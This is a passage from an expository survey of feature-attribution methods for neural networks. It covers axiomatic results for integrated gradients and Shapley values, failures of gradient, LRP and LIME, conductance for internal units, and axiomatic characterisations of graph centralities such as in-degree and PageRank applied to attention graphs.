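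They then argued for uniqueness with two claims, both false as stated. The first is that only path methods, which integrate gradients along some path from baseline to input, satisfy implementation invariance, the dummy property, linearity and completeness. The second is that only the straight path preserves symmetry.

The first relied on a theorem about sharing costs, where serving more people never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share. Neural networks have no such restrictions, and Lundstrom and colleagues show that this allows paths that double back. For example, a path for x₁x₂ can go from (0, 0) to (2, 0), then to (2, 1), then back to (1, 1). The output does not change on the first leg, rises by 2 on the second as x₂ increases, and falls by 1 on the third as x₁ decreases. The scores are therefore −1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. They sum to 1, as completeness requires, but x₁'s score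 is negative even though raising x₁ never lowers the output anywhere on the path.

Lundstrom and colleagues rule this out by adding an axiom called *non-decreasing positivity*. It requires that if moving features from their baseline values towards their input values never lowers the output, no score is negative. The remaining methods average over monotone paths, on which no feature moves back towards its baseline value. The Shapley value with baseline removal is one of these methods, because it averages over the n! paths that switch features on one at a time.

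The second claim fails because symmetry preservation applies only when two features have matching values. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn satisfy it with a path that is straight when the values match and curved otherwise. For x₁x₂ at (1, 0.5), this path gives scores of 0.4 and 0.1, while integrated gradients gives 0.25 to each feature. They repair the claim by adding Sundararajan and Najmi's condition that changing a feature's units must not change its score, which forces the path to keep the same shape for every input.

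They prove four uniqueness results in all.

| Methods considered | Conditions that leave only integrated gradients |
|---|---|
| Methods that follow one monotone path | Symmetry preservation; unaffected by changes of units |
| All baseline methods | Linearity; completeness; non-decreasing positivity; unaffected by changes of units; proportionality |
| All baseline methods | Linearity; completeness; dummy property; symmetric monotonicity |
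| All baseline methods, for smooth models | Splits products in proportion to powers; scores for a model's Taylor approximations approach the scores for the model |

A baseline method here is any rule that takes a function, an input and a baseline and returns a score for each feature. The first three results also apply to ReLU networks wherever integrated gradients is defined, though the third needs a slightly stronger condition for these networks. The second result fixes Sundararajan and Najmi's uniqueness claim for integrated gradients, which had the same gap as the 2017 claim.

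*Proportionality* requires each score to be proportional to the feature's value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (1, 3), integrated gradients gives 16 and 48, while the Shapley values are 19 and 45. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that this condition looks more natural for dividing the return on an investment than for explaining a model. *Symmetric monotonicity* compares features across models. If one model's output is always at least as sensitive to feature j as another's is to feature i, then j's score per unit of change must be at least as high as i's.

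Each of these theorems relies on a condition that someone could reasonably reject, so they do not show that integrated gradients is the best method in general. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best method exists. The theorems are most useful to someone who already wants one of those conditions.

### Checking the popular scores

Many widely used methods fail more basic requirements.

| Method | Sensitivity | Implementation invariance | Completeness |
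|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| Gradient × input | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| Guided backpropagation | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| DeepLIFT | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Can fail | Fails | Holds except for credit lost to constants |
| LIME | Can fail | Holds | Not guaranteed |
| Integrated gradients | Holds | Holds | Holds |

In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so using it as the importance score gives x no credit for raising the output from 0 to 1. Multiplying the gradient by the input still gives 0. Gradient × input can also give far too much credit. For ReLU(x − 1) at x = 1.01, the output is only 0.01, but gradient × input is 1.01.

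**Guided backpropagation.** This method sends a signal back through the network as an ordinary gradient calculation does, but each ReLU blocks negative signals. Consider the network

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)).

With x₁ = 3, raising x₂ from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 2 to 1. Guided backpropagation still gives x₂ a score of zero, because the signal that reaches x₂'s ReLU is negative. The method also violates implementation invariance. A network can compute −x directly or as ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x), and at x = 1 guided backpropagation gives −1 for the first version and 0 for the second.

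**DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation.** DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation at the baseline and passes credit back through the network in proportion to the differences. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and has each unit divide its share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the network above with

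ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)),

which computes the same function. At (3, 1), both methods give 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network but 2 and −1 for the second.

DeepLIFT scores the inputs differently in the two networks. In the first, the quantity inside the outer ReLU rises from −1 at the baseline to 1 at the input, but the output rises only from 0 to 1. DeepLIFT therefore halves the contributions of 3 and −1 to 1.5 and −0.5. In the second, the inner ReLU has already removed the part of x₁ that had no effect, so DeepLIFT leaves the contributions of 2 and −1 unchanged. Both pairs of scores still sum to 1.

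Sundararajan and colleagues say that LRP satisfies sensitivity, but versions that assign credit to constants can violate it. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the ReLU outputs 0, so the constant 1 gets all the credit and x gets none.

LIME satisfies implementation invariance because it uses only the model's outputs. But it fits a simple model to nearby inputs, which may all lie in a flat region. If it samples 1 − ReLU(1 − x) only between 1.5 and 2.5, every output is 1 and the fitted slope is zero.

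### Relevance propagation in transformers

LRP needs only one backward pass, so researchers have adapted it to transformers, the networks behind most language models. Its main attraction is *conservation*, which is completeness applied layer by layer. *Playing the network backward* (2026) identifies attention and layer normalisation as the parts of a transformer that break conservation, because the attention weights and the mean and variance used to rescale each token's vector depend on the input.

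Normalisation can make the scores sum to zero. If rescaling a vector doesn't change the normalised result, the gradient along that vector is zero, so multiplying each coordinate by its gradient and adding the products gives exactly zero. A common remedy is to hold the scaling factor fixed during the backward pass, which treats the normalisation step as linear.

Researchers disagree about how to assign credit through attention. CP-LRP, short for conservative propagation, holds the attention weights fixed and sends all the credit through the values, the information that attention moves between tokens. AttnLRP gives half the credit to the weights and traces it back to the tokens that determined them. This captures the influence a token has by redirecting attention, which CP-LRP leaves out, but it conserves less of the total credit. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) measured how much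 of the total survived in image transformers in *HiLRP*, and found 0.29 with AttnLRP's treatment of attention and 0.82 with CP-LRP's. The AttnLRP version was better at locating objects in a standard image transformer. They also note that a map whose scores sum to zero still has a highest-scoring pixel and can pass a localisation test. A good ranking is therefore weak evidence that the scores are valid shares.

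*Revisiting LRP* (2025) proves that when a model adds position vectors to its input, a method that leaves out the credit belonging to those vectors violates conservation.

The newer rules still violate implementation invariance. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that AttnLRP's scores for x₁x₂x₃ depend on the order of multiplication, as Deep SHAP's do. At (2, 3, 4), the scores are 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, but 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies x₂ and x₃ first.

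They also trained a small attention network without a softmax, the step that normally turns attention scores into weights. Leaving it out let them change the order of multiplication without changing the network's output. On images of handwritten digits, the AttnLRP scores for the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79, while the integrated gradients scores had a correlation of 1.

Integrated gradients did badly in their other tests, though. In BERT, an older language model, its scores had a correlation of −0.05 with leave-one-out scores on short film reviews and 0.00 on longer ones. CP-LRP reached 0.52 on the short reviews and 0.26 on the long ones, and AttnLRP reached 0.22 and 0.25. A low correlation with leave-one-out is not conclusive, because leave-one-out has its own faults. But on the long reviews, removing integrated gradients' highest-ranked words first also did less damage than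 removing its lowest-ranked words first. Satisfying the axioms did not make its ranking useful for predicting the effect of deletions.

### Scores for units inside the network

The same approach can score internal units. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2019), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, define the *conductance* of a unit y as the part of the integrated gradients that flows through it:

Cond(y) = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) · (dy/dt) dt.

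The input still moves along the straight path from the baseline. At each point, we multiply the output's sensitivity to the unit by the unit's rate of change.

Suppose a network computes the toy model as g − 2gn, with one unit for "good" and another for the combination "not good". Conductance splits each word's score between the two units.

| Word | Through the "good" unit | Through the "not good" unit | Total |
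|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| good | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| film | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Conductance** | **1** | **−2** | **−1** |

We can now see that "good" gets zero because it raises the output through one unit and lowers it by the same amount through the other.

Simpler unit scores have known faults. A ReLU's activation is never negative, so it doesn't indicate whether the unit raised or lowered the output. Gradient × activation fails when the output is saturated. For example, if y = 2x and the output is min(y, 1), then at x = 1 the gradient and the score are both zero, while conductance gives y a score of 1, the full output.

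Dhamdhere and colleagues require linearity, the dummy property and completeness for the units in a layer, plus *partition consistency*. It applies when the inputs and units can be divided into matching groups, with each group of units depending only on its own group of inputs. Each group of units must then have the same total score as its inputs. Conductance satisfies all four axioms, but Dhamdhere and colleagues do not prove that it is the only method that does. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that a unit's activation can rise and then fall as the input moves along its straight path. A uniqueness proof restricted to monotone paths would therefore exclude conductance.

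Dhamdhere and colleagues also used several scores to choose groups of units from an image network, then trained a simple classifier on the chosen groups. Averaged over four tasks with five categories each, the classifier was 69% accurate with five groups chosen by conductance and 57% with five chosen by gradient × activation. With 20 groups, the accuracies were 88% and 84%. These results show that high-conductance units carry information about the category, but not that the original network relies on them. Lundstrom and colleagues tested reliance more directly by switching units off in order of average conductance. In a convolutional layer, accuracy fell quickly when they started with the highest-ranked units. In a layer near the output, the order made little difference.

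*RelP* (2025) scores internal units with propagation rules instead. It holds attention weights constant, so it gives a unit no credit for steering attention.

Another option is to apply integrated gradients directly between two layers. *Interpretability*, a post by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues for using this to measure how strongly features in neighbouring layers interact. One advantage is that it takes less compute. With d features in each layer, testing every pair by removal takes about d² runs, while integrated gradients takes about d backward passes for each point on the path.

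The post also proposes an axiom about the coordinates used to describe a layer's activation vector. If we rotate the axes so that the vector lies along one of them, that axis should get all the credit, because every other coordinate is zero. The post sketches a proof that only the straight path satisfies this axiom. The sketch starts from the cost-sharing theorem, so it also needs something like non-decreasing positivity to exclude paths that double back.

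This axiom conflicts with partition consistency. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider x₁x₂ at (1, 1), where integrated gradients gives each input ½. Suppose a hidden layer contains y₁ = x₁² and y₂ = x₂, so the output is √y₁ · y₂. A straight path in the hidden layer gives y₁ a score of ⅓ and y₂ ⅔. (They print ⅔ for y₁ because they omit a factor of ½, but their argument still works.) Partition consistency requires ½ for each, since y₁ depends only on x₁ and y₂ only on x₂. Conductance gives ½ because it follows the curved path that the hidden units take as the inputs move in a straight line. We must therefore choose between scores that treat all axes alike within a layer and scores that agree with those of the inputs.

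Apollo Research leaves the choice of baseline open. Zero is simple, and the average activation over a dataset is another natural choice. But passing a layer's average activation through the next step usually does not produce the next layer's average, so the scores no longer account for how far the next layer's activations are from their own baseline.

### Implementation invariance when the implementation is the subject

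Requiring that the implementation make no difference makes sense for input scores, even when researchers study a network's internal units to learn how it computes its output. For x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), integrated gradients gives each input 8, whichever pair the network multiplies first. If the network multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, their product is an internal unit with a conductance of 16. If it multiplies x₂ and x₃ first, that unit does not exist, and the product of x₂ and x₃ gets 16 instead. Researchers can therefore learn the order of multiplication from the unit scores, while the input scores stay the same. With AttnLRP, the order changes the input scores too.

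Apollo Research restates the axiom for unit scores. If two networks have the same activations in one layer and compute a later activation from them by the same function, the attributions from that layer to the later activation must be the same in both networks. The scores can therefore depend on which units a network has, but not on how it carries out the steps in between.

We still have to decide which intermediate results count as units. Attention without a softmax multiplies three matrices, Q, K and V, which hold the tokens' queries, keys and values. Multiplying them as (QKᵀ)V produces a matrix of weights between tokens along the way, while Q(KᵀV) gives the same output without producing one. So only the first network has weights between tokens that can be given importance scores.

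## The view that importance is position in a graph

We can score a token by its position in the attention graph instead of by how the output depends on it. Each attention weight in this graph is a link from one token to a token it attends to. Most of the theory for this comes from sociology and web search, where researchers have links between people or pages but no function whose output they could divide among inputs.

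*Link Analysis Ranking* (Borodin, Roberts and colleagues, 2005) treats a link from one web page to another as an endorsement. We can similarly read attention weights as a record of where each token gets its information. Tokens exchange information only through attention, so a token that no other token attends to cannot affect the others, whatever it contains. A graph score also needs no baseline or value function. One run of the model produces all the weights, but nothing ties the scores to the output.

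The scores in this section count incoming links. This suits an attention graph, where a link into a token means that another token uses it. In an attribution graph, the links run from causes to effects, so finding the most influential features requires reversing the links first.

### From counting links to following them

The simplest score is a node's *in-degree*, the number of links that point to it. Boldi and Vigna compare it to an election in which every link is a vote. All votes count equally, so someone who creates a hundred pages can cast a hundred votes for a page of their own.

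Katz's index, which dates from 1953, also takes the voters' scores into account. Each node gets 1 point of its own plus a fraction β of the score of every node that links to it:

K(v) = 1 + β Σ K(u),

where the sum runs over the nodes u that link to v. PageRank has the same form, but each node divides its score equally among the nodes it links to. If out(u) is the number of links that leave u, and α is the damping factor, then

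P(v) = 1 + α Σ P(u) / out(u).

Consider a graph with seven nodes. Nodes a and b link to y, y links to z, and c and d link to w. With α = 0.85, PageRank gives a, b, c and d a score of 1 each, because they have no incoming links. Both y and w score 1 + 0.85 × 2 = 2.7, and z scores 1 + 0.85 × 2.7 = 3.295. In-degree ranks y and w first, with two incoming links each. PageRank ranks z first, because its only incoming link comes from y, which has two incoming links.

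We can also calculate z's score by adding up the paths that lead to it. It gets 1 for itself, 0.85 for the path from y, and 0.85² = 0.7225 for each of the two-step paths from a and b. *Axiomatic Characterization of PageRank* describes the score in terms of a web surfer who follows a link with probability α at each step and otherwise stops. If one surfer starts at each of the seven nodes, together they visit z 3.295 times on average.

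Katz's index with β = 0.85 gives the same scores here, since no node has more than one outgoing link. If y also linked to an eighth node, Katz's index would pass y's full score to both targets, giving each 3.295, while PageRank would split that score between them, giving each 1 + 0.85 × 1.35 = 2.1475.

To compare the two in general, let A be the table with a 1 in row u, column v if u links to v, and a 0 otherwise. Let Ā be the same table with each row divided by its sum, leaving rows of zeros alone. If **1** is a row of n ones and I is the identity matrix, then

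Katz = **1**(I + βA + β²A² + …)

PageRank = [(1 − α)/n] · **1**(I + αĀ + α²Ā² + …).

Boldi and Vigna point out that when α = β, the two measures differ only in the constant and the row normalisation. The constant (1 − α)/n multiplies every score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the ranking, and the version that gives each node 1 point omits it.

Row normalisation also keeps the sum finite, so PageRank exists for any α less than 1. Katz's index has no such normalisation. When three nodes all link to one another, the number of paths into each node doubles with every extra step, so the index exists only if β is less than ½.

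For a single attention head, Katz's index and PageRank give the same ranking if they use the same damping factor, because each row of attention weights already sums to 1 and Ā therefore equals A. As the damping factor approaches 1, the ranking approaches that of the undamped random walk that Erel and colleagues use.

A surfer who reaches z or w has nowhere to go, because those nodes have no outgoing links. Boldi and Vigna list several remedies. Sending the surfer to a random node multiplies every score by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. Adding a link from each such node to itself changes the ranking. In the example, it would raise z to about 22 and w to 18 but leave y at 2.7, breaking the tie between y and w. The calculations here use no remedy.

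### Three properties that leave only in-degree

Borodin and colleagues prove that any method that satisfies a short list of properties must rank nodes by in-degree. They consider unweighted graphs with at least three nodes and no links from a node to itself.

- **Label independence:** renaming the nodes does not change their scores.
- **Inclusion monotonicity:** if every node that links to j also links to k, then k scores at least as high as j. The strict version adds that k scores higher than j if k also has a link that j lacks.
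- **Strict rank locality:** changing the links into some nodes never alters the order of the other nodes.

Borodin and colleagues give examples of sensible methods that violate the first two properties, even though both seem hard to reject. One search method averages the scores of linking pages that belong to the same domain, so its scores depend on which page is which. A rule that always ranks the first token of a text highest would also violate label independence. Another method scores a page by the average quality of the pages that link to it instead of the total, so an extra link from a poor page can lower the score.

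Strict rank locality is demanding because it allows changes of any size. If we rewired the entire graph except for the links into two nodes, those two would have to stay in the same order, so their order can depend only on which nodes link to them. Sports rankings have a similar axiom, called independence of irrelevant matches, which *An impossibility theorem for paired comparisons* (2016) traces to work by Rubinstein in 1980. It requires the order of two players to stay the same when the result of a match between two other players changes. Ranking players by the sum of their own results satisfies it.

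The theorem states that any method with label independence, strict inclusion monotonicity and strict rank locality ranks the nodes exactly by in-degree. (The published definition of strict monotonicity says "if and only if", which in-degree itself would violate, but the proof needs only the version above.) The seven-node graph shows how the proof works. In-degree ranks w above z, and the three properties leave no alternative:

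1. Delete the links from a and b to y, and add a link from c to a. None of these links points to z or w, so by strict rank locality their order stays the same. The remaining links are y→z, c→w, d→w and c→a.
2. In this new graph, z and a must tie. Suppose a scored lower than z. Replace the link c→w with y→w. Only the links into w have changed, so a must still score lower than z. But the result is the same graph with the names y and c swapped and the names z and a swapped, so by label independence z must now score lower than a. This is a contradiction, and supposing that a scored higher leads to one in the same way.
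3. The only node that links to a is c, which also links to w, and w has another link from d. By strict inclusion monotonicity, w outranks a. Since z ties with a, w outranks z too, both in the new graph and in the original.

The general proof follows the same steps with sets of nodes in place of single ones.

Each property is necessary. Without label independence, we could give some nodes' votes more weight than others'. Without monotonicity, we could give a score of 1 to every node with an odd number of links and 0 to the rest. The weaker form of monotonicity only prevents a node with more links from ranking below one with fewer. The two may still tie, so we could give every node the same score.

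Some methods that follow links still produce the same ranking as in-degree. Boldi and Vigna note that when every link runs in both directions, an undamped random walk visits each node in proportion to its number of links. Borodin and colleagues describe a similar result for SALSA, a search algorithm whose random walk alternates between following links backwards and forwards. SALSA ranks pages by in-degree whenever the walk can get from any linked-to page to any other.

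The theorem doesn't extend directly to attention graphs, because their links have weights. The natural equivalent of in-degree is the sum of the weights into a token, but we could also sum their squares. Both scores have label independence and strict rank locality, and both rise when any incoming weight rises, but they can rank tokens differently. A token with two incoming weights of 0.5 ranks above a token with one of 0.9 by the plain sum (1 to 0.9), but below it by the sum of squares (0.5 to 0.81). For weighted graphs, many rankings therefore satisfy all three properties.

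### Why PageRank cannot be local

Borodin and colleagues prove that PageRank has label independence and strict inclusion monotonicity. Any algorithm that has these two properties and strict rank locality must rank nodes as in-degree does. PageRank's ranking can differ from in-degree's, so PageRank must violate strict rank locality. Deleting the links from a and b to y shows this violation.

| Node | In-degree before | In-degree after | PageRank before | PageRank after |
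|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 2 | 0 | 2.7 | 1 |
| z | 1 | 1 | 3.295 | 1.85 |
| w | 2 | 2 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

PageRank moves z from above w to below it, although no link into z or w has changed. Adding a link from y to an eighth node would also put z below w, since z's score would fall to 2.1475. Katz's index does not split y's score, so the added link would not reverse the ranking, but z still falls below w when y loses its links.

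Whether this is a fault depends on what the links represent. PageRank's designers wanted links from high-quality pages to count for more. If y's standing affects how much its endorsement counts, a change in y's standing must be able to move z in the ranking. In sport, a win over a strong opponent should count for more, and we learn how strong an opponent is partly from their matches against other people. *An impossibility theorem for paired comparisons* proves that independence of irrelevant matches is incompatible with another natural requirement, a kind of monotonicity.

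Altman and Tennenholtz found a similar conflict between axioms for ranking agents who vote for one another. One axiom, transitivity, concerns how the effects of votes carry over from one agent to the next. The other is a version of the independence condition from the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about elections. No general ranking rule satisfies both, even under various restrictions on who votes for whom, but a ranking is possible with a weaker form of transitivity. They also use their independence condition to characterise approval voting, which counts votes.

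There are also good arguments for locality. If a ranking is local, we can check the order of two tokens by looking only at the links into them. With PageRank, we may have to examine the whole graph to find out why z beat w, and the reason may be a link several steps away. Someone who wants to promote z can also do so less visibly by creating pages that link to y. And looking beyond direct links may not improve the results. In 2013, Boldi and Vigna found few studies of how well PageRank works in search, most of them negative, and noted that in-degree sometimes does better than more sophisticated measures.

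For a neural network, we can check whether information travels along the paths that a score counts. If y reads from z in one layer, and a and b read from y in the next, information from z can reach a and b through y. If a and b stop reading from y, z loses that influence, and its score should fall. But within one attention layer, all the tokens read at the same time, so when a reads from y, it gets the information y had before y read from z. PageRank on a single head's weights still counts the two-step path from a to z, even though no information travels along it. Violating strict rank locality is justified when the graph covers several layers in the right order, but much harder to justify when it covers only one.

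Borodin and colleagues introduce strict rank locality because it helps to characterise in-degree, and they describe locality as "of no immediate practical use". So their theorem is an argument for in-degree only if someone already has a reason to want a local ranking.

### Six axioms that leave only PageRank

*Axiomatic Characterization of PageRank*, by Tomasz Wąs and Oskar Skibski, identifies the assumptions behind PageRank in the same way. Its graphs can have several links from one node to another, and each node has a weight of its own, which was 1 in the example. The six axioms are:

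- **Node Deletion:** removing a node without any links does not change the other nodes' scores. After we delete the links from a and b, for instance, we can remove both nodes without affecting z.
- **Edge Deletion:** removing a link from u can only affect nodes that we can reach by following links from u. Deleting c→w cannot change the score of y or z.
- **Edge Multiplication:** duplicating all of a node's outgoing links the same number of times changes nothing. If y linked to z a thousand times instead of once, z would still score 3.295.
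- **Edge Swap:** if two nodes have the same score and the same number of outgoing links, they can exchange the targets of two links without changing any score. For example, a could link to w and c could link to y.
- **Node Redirect:** if two nodes have identical outgoing links, merging them adds their scores together and leaves the other scores alone.
- **Baseline:** a node without any links scores its own weight.

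Any score that satisfies all six properties is PageRank for some damping factor of at least 0 and less than 1. The proof starts with small graphs. The score of a node without incoming links must equal its weight. If that node has a single link, to a node with a weight of 0, the second node's score must be a fixed fraction of the first's, and that fraction is the damping factor. If it links to k such nodes instead, each node's score must be an equal share of that amount. Wąs and Skibski then extend the result to all graphs without cycles, and finally to graphs with cycles.

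The axioms do not determine the damping factor α, which can change the ranking. In the seven-node graph, z scores 1 + α + 2α² and w scores 1 + 2α. So z ranks first if α is greater than ½, w ranks above z if α is smaller, and they tie at ½. The usual value of 0.85 is a convention, so PageRank's uniqueness still leaves an important choice open, just as the Shapley value's uniqueness leaves open how to remove features.

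Dropping an axiom shows what it contributes. If each node divides its own weight, instead of its score, among the nodes it links to, the resulting measure satisfies every axiom except Edge Swap, and it ignores paths longer than one step. Edge Swap therefore makes indirect links count. Another measure, PageRank with a damping factor that falls as the total weight of the graph grows, violates only Node Deletion, because adding an unconnected node changes the other nodes' scores.

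Three of the axioms separate in-degree, Katz's index and PageRank.

| Axiom | In-degree | Katz's index | PageRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node Deletion | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Edge Deletion | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Edge Multiplication | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Edge Swap | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Node Redirect | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Baseline | Fails | Holds | Holds |

The results for Katz's index apply to graphs in which its sum is finite. In-degree fails Node Redirect because merging a and b would leave y with one link instead of two.

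Edge Multiplication protects a search engine against pages that repeat their links, but it can be a serious fault elsewhere. Researchers have used PageRank to find the best tennis player in history by drawing a link from the loser of each match to the winner. Wąs and Skibski point out that if the top-ranked player's defeats were multiplied by 1,000, nobody's score would change, so that player would still rank first despite having the most defeats. In an attribution graph with its links reversed, the same axiom means that making every effect on an internal feature 1,000 times smaller would not reduce the credit that the feature passes back to its causes.

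Was and Skibski (2021), in *An Axiom System for Feedback Centralities*, show that this is the crucial difference between PageRank and Katz's index. They characterise each with five axioms, four of them shared. The fifth is Edge Multiplication for PageRank and *Edge Compensation* for Katz's index. Edge Compensation requires that multiplying a node's outgoing link weights by some number, while dividing its incoming link weights and its own weight by the same number, divides the node's score by that number and leaves all other scores unchanged. In the example, halving y's own weight and the weights of its incoming links reduces its score from 2.7 to 1.35, and doubling the weight of y→z then keeps z at 3.295.

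They explain the difference by what moves through the network. Katz's index suits things that each node copies to all its neighbours, such as a virus or news, while PageRank suits things that a node has to divide among them, such as money or a surfer's time.

### A weaker kind of locality

PageRank does satisfy a different property, which Was and Skibski call *Locality*. This means that a node's score depends only on the part of the graph it is connected to, ignoring the direction of the links. Locality follows from the first two axioms for PageRank. We can delete every link in a separate part of the graph without changing the score of w, since none of those links leads to w, and then delete the nodes left without links.

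In the seven-node graph, a, b, y and z form one part and c, d and w form another. Deleting the links from a and b to y leaves w at 2.7, as Locality requires. Locality allows z to fall because z is in the part that changed. Strict rank locality fails because it compares z with w, and Locality does not restrict comparisons between nodes.

Neither property implies the other. If we multiply each node's in-degree by the total number of nodes, the order of any two nodes still depends only on the links into them. But adding an unconnected node raises the other nodes' scores, which violates Locality. Similarly, if PageRank includes the constant (1 − α)/n, adding nodes anywhere in the graph lowers the other nodes' scores. The order stays the same, so this matters only to someone who uses the scores themselves.

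### Shapley values on a graph

The graph view and the fair-share view overlap, because we can treat the nodes of a graph as players. Skibski, Michalak and Rahwan (2018), in *Axiomatic Characterization of Game-Theoretic Centrality*, study scores computed in two steps. First, a rule assigns a value to every set of nodes based on the graph. Then the Shapley value, or a related formula, turns those values into a score for each node. They consider undirected graphs with unweighted links and a fixed set of nodes.

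Their first theorem tells us very little because it covers every possible centrality measure on these graphs, including completely arbitrary ones. We can calculate the scores by any method and define the value of a set as the sum of its members' scores. Each node then adds exactly its own score to any set it joins, so the Shapley value returns the scores we started with.

The theorems become informative when they restrict what the value of a set can depend on.

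| The value of a set S depends only on | Measures that result |
|---|---|
| The links within S and the links among the remaining nodes | Exactly those with *fairness* |
| The nodes in S and the links within S | Exactly those with *edge balanced contributions* |
| The links within S | Exactly those with *balanced contributions* that give every node 0 when the graph has no links |

Fairness, which the economist Roger Myerson introduced, requires a new link to change the scores of the two nodes it connects by the same amount. Balanced contributions requires that, for any two nodes u and v, removing all of u's links changes v's score by as much as removing all of v's links changes u's. Edge balanced contributions applies the same idea to two links. If a second link changes how much a node gains from the first, the first must change how much a node gains from the second by the same amount.

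In-degree, which for undirected graphs is the number of links a node has, belongs to all three groups. If the value of a set of nodes is twice the number of links within it, each node's Shapley value equals its in-degree, because every link adds 2 to the total and the Shapley value gives 1 to each end. In a chain u–v–x, for example, node v adds 0 if it joins first, 2 if it joins second and 4 if it joins last. The average is 2, which is v's number of links.

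Attachment centrality uses a different value, which gives higher scores to nodes that hold the network together. The value of a set is twice the difference between its number of nodes and its number of connected pieces. In the chain, this gives the same scores as counting links. In a triangle, each node has two links but scores only 4/3, because any two of the three links are enough to connect all the nodes.

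PageRank is not in any of the three groups. Suppose v and x are linked and u has no links. If every link counts in both directions and α = 0.85, u scores 1 and v scores about 6.67. Linking u to v raises u to about 5.14 and v to about 9.73. So u gains about 4.1 and v gains about 3.1, but fairness requires the gains to be equal. Skibski and colleagues accept that fairness is often the wrong requirement, because a link between two people may benefit the one with lower standing more. They recommend game-theoretic measures mainly for properties such as connectivity, where both ends of a link should get equal credit.

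Some natural games also fall outside the three groups. One, designed to find influential people in a social network, values a set of nodes by counting its members and all their neighbours. Whichever arrives first among a node and its neighbours gets the credit for reaching that node, so each node effectively divides 1 point equally among itself and its neighbours. In the chain, v scores ½ + ⅓ + ½ = 4/3, and u and x score 5/6 each. This is a Shapley value, but it splits credit in much the same way as a single step of PageRank. The game falls outside the three groups because the value of a set depends on links between the set and the rest of the graph.

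Skibski and colleagues leave directed graphs to future work. Attention graphs and attribution graphs are directed and weighted, so the three informative results do not apply to them. The first construction does, but only because it works for any scores. The totals also differ from those in the fair-share view. The scores sum to twice the number of links in the link-counting game and to the number of nodes in the influence game. For the scores to be shares of a model's output, the value of a set of nodes would have to be the network's output with only those nodes active, and we would again need to decide what replaces the missing ones.

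## The view that a ranking must answer a stated question

Leave-one-out and add-one rank the words in "not good film" differently because they answer different questions. Leave-one-out shows which deletion changes the output most, and add-one shows which word has the largest effect on its own. The Shapley ranking, which ties "good" with "film", gives the wrong answer to both.

A third view of importance is that we can judge a ranking only after stating the question it is meant to answer, and that we should then check how well it answers that question. Satisfying a list of axioms isn't enough, because a method can satisfy every axiom and still give the wrong answer.

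### What a score reveals about small changes

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) describes researchers who studied the eligibility rules for clinical trials and took a Shapley value close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the measured survival benefit. This is risky because, in the toy model, "good" has a Shapley value of zero, but deleting it changes the output from −1 to 0.

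Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading a score as a hypothesis test to find out how much a user can learn from it. The user picks an input, a feature and a small range around the feature's current value, then describes two ways the model might behave in that range, such as the output staying flat or rising. Using only the scores, the user has to decide which description fits.

Two rates measure the quality of the test. Suppose the null hypothesis is that the model is flat. The true negative rate is the probability that the user accepts "flat" when it is correct, and the true positive rate is the probability that the user rejects it when the other description is correct. Each rate is the worst case over all models that fit the corresponding description. A user who ignores the scores and rejects "flat" with probability p has a true negative rate of 1 − p and a true positive rate of p, so the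 two sum to 1.

By the theorem, the two rates can't sum to more than 1 for any complete and linear method, including SHAP and integrated gradients. In the worst case, the scores are no better than random guessing. The proof uses a weak form of linearity, which requires only that when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends on its own function alone.

The theorem also requires that some of the baseline lie outside the small range, and that the class of possible models include functions that follow either description inside the range and are piecewise linear outside it. Moderately large ReLU networks meet the second condition. Linear models don't, and most attribution methods do recover their behaviour.

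The proof works by changing the model far from the input. Suppose a single feature has a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, and we want to know what the model does between 0.9 and 1.1. We can draw one model that rises in this range, one that falls and one that stays flat, all with an output of 1 at the input. Outside the range, we can draw straight lines that bring all three to an output of 1 at the baseline. Completeness then gives the feature a score of 1 − 1 = 0 in all three models. If we bring them all to −4 at the baseline instead, the score is 5 in all three. The example extends to more features if the models ignore them, because the two axioms then give those features a score of zero.

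The rising model and the flat model have identical scores, so any test based on the scores rejects "flat" with the same probability p for both. Its true negative rate is therefore at most 1 − p, and its true positive rate is at most p. The same limits apply to a test based on the ranking, because identical scores produce identical rankings. Bilodeau and colleagues write in a summary of their work that for every model a test gets right, there is an equally simple one that it gets wrong.

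The theorem is about what users can infer from SHAP and integrated gradients scores. Both methods satisfy completeness and linearity, so some later papers are wrong to report that the theorem makes these properties incompatible.

The gradient does better on questions about small changes to an input. At x = 2, where 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is flat, the gradient gives x a score of zero. This violates sensitivity, but it correctly answers whether a small change in x would matter. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that the gradient is reliable for small enough changes. How small depends on the model, since a model can be flat at the input and steep very close to it.

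### Average cases and direct tests

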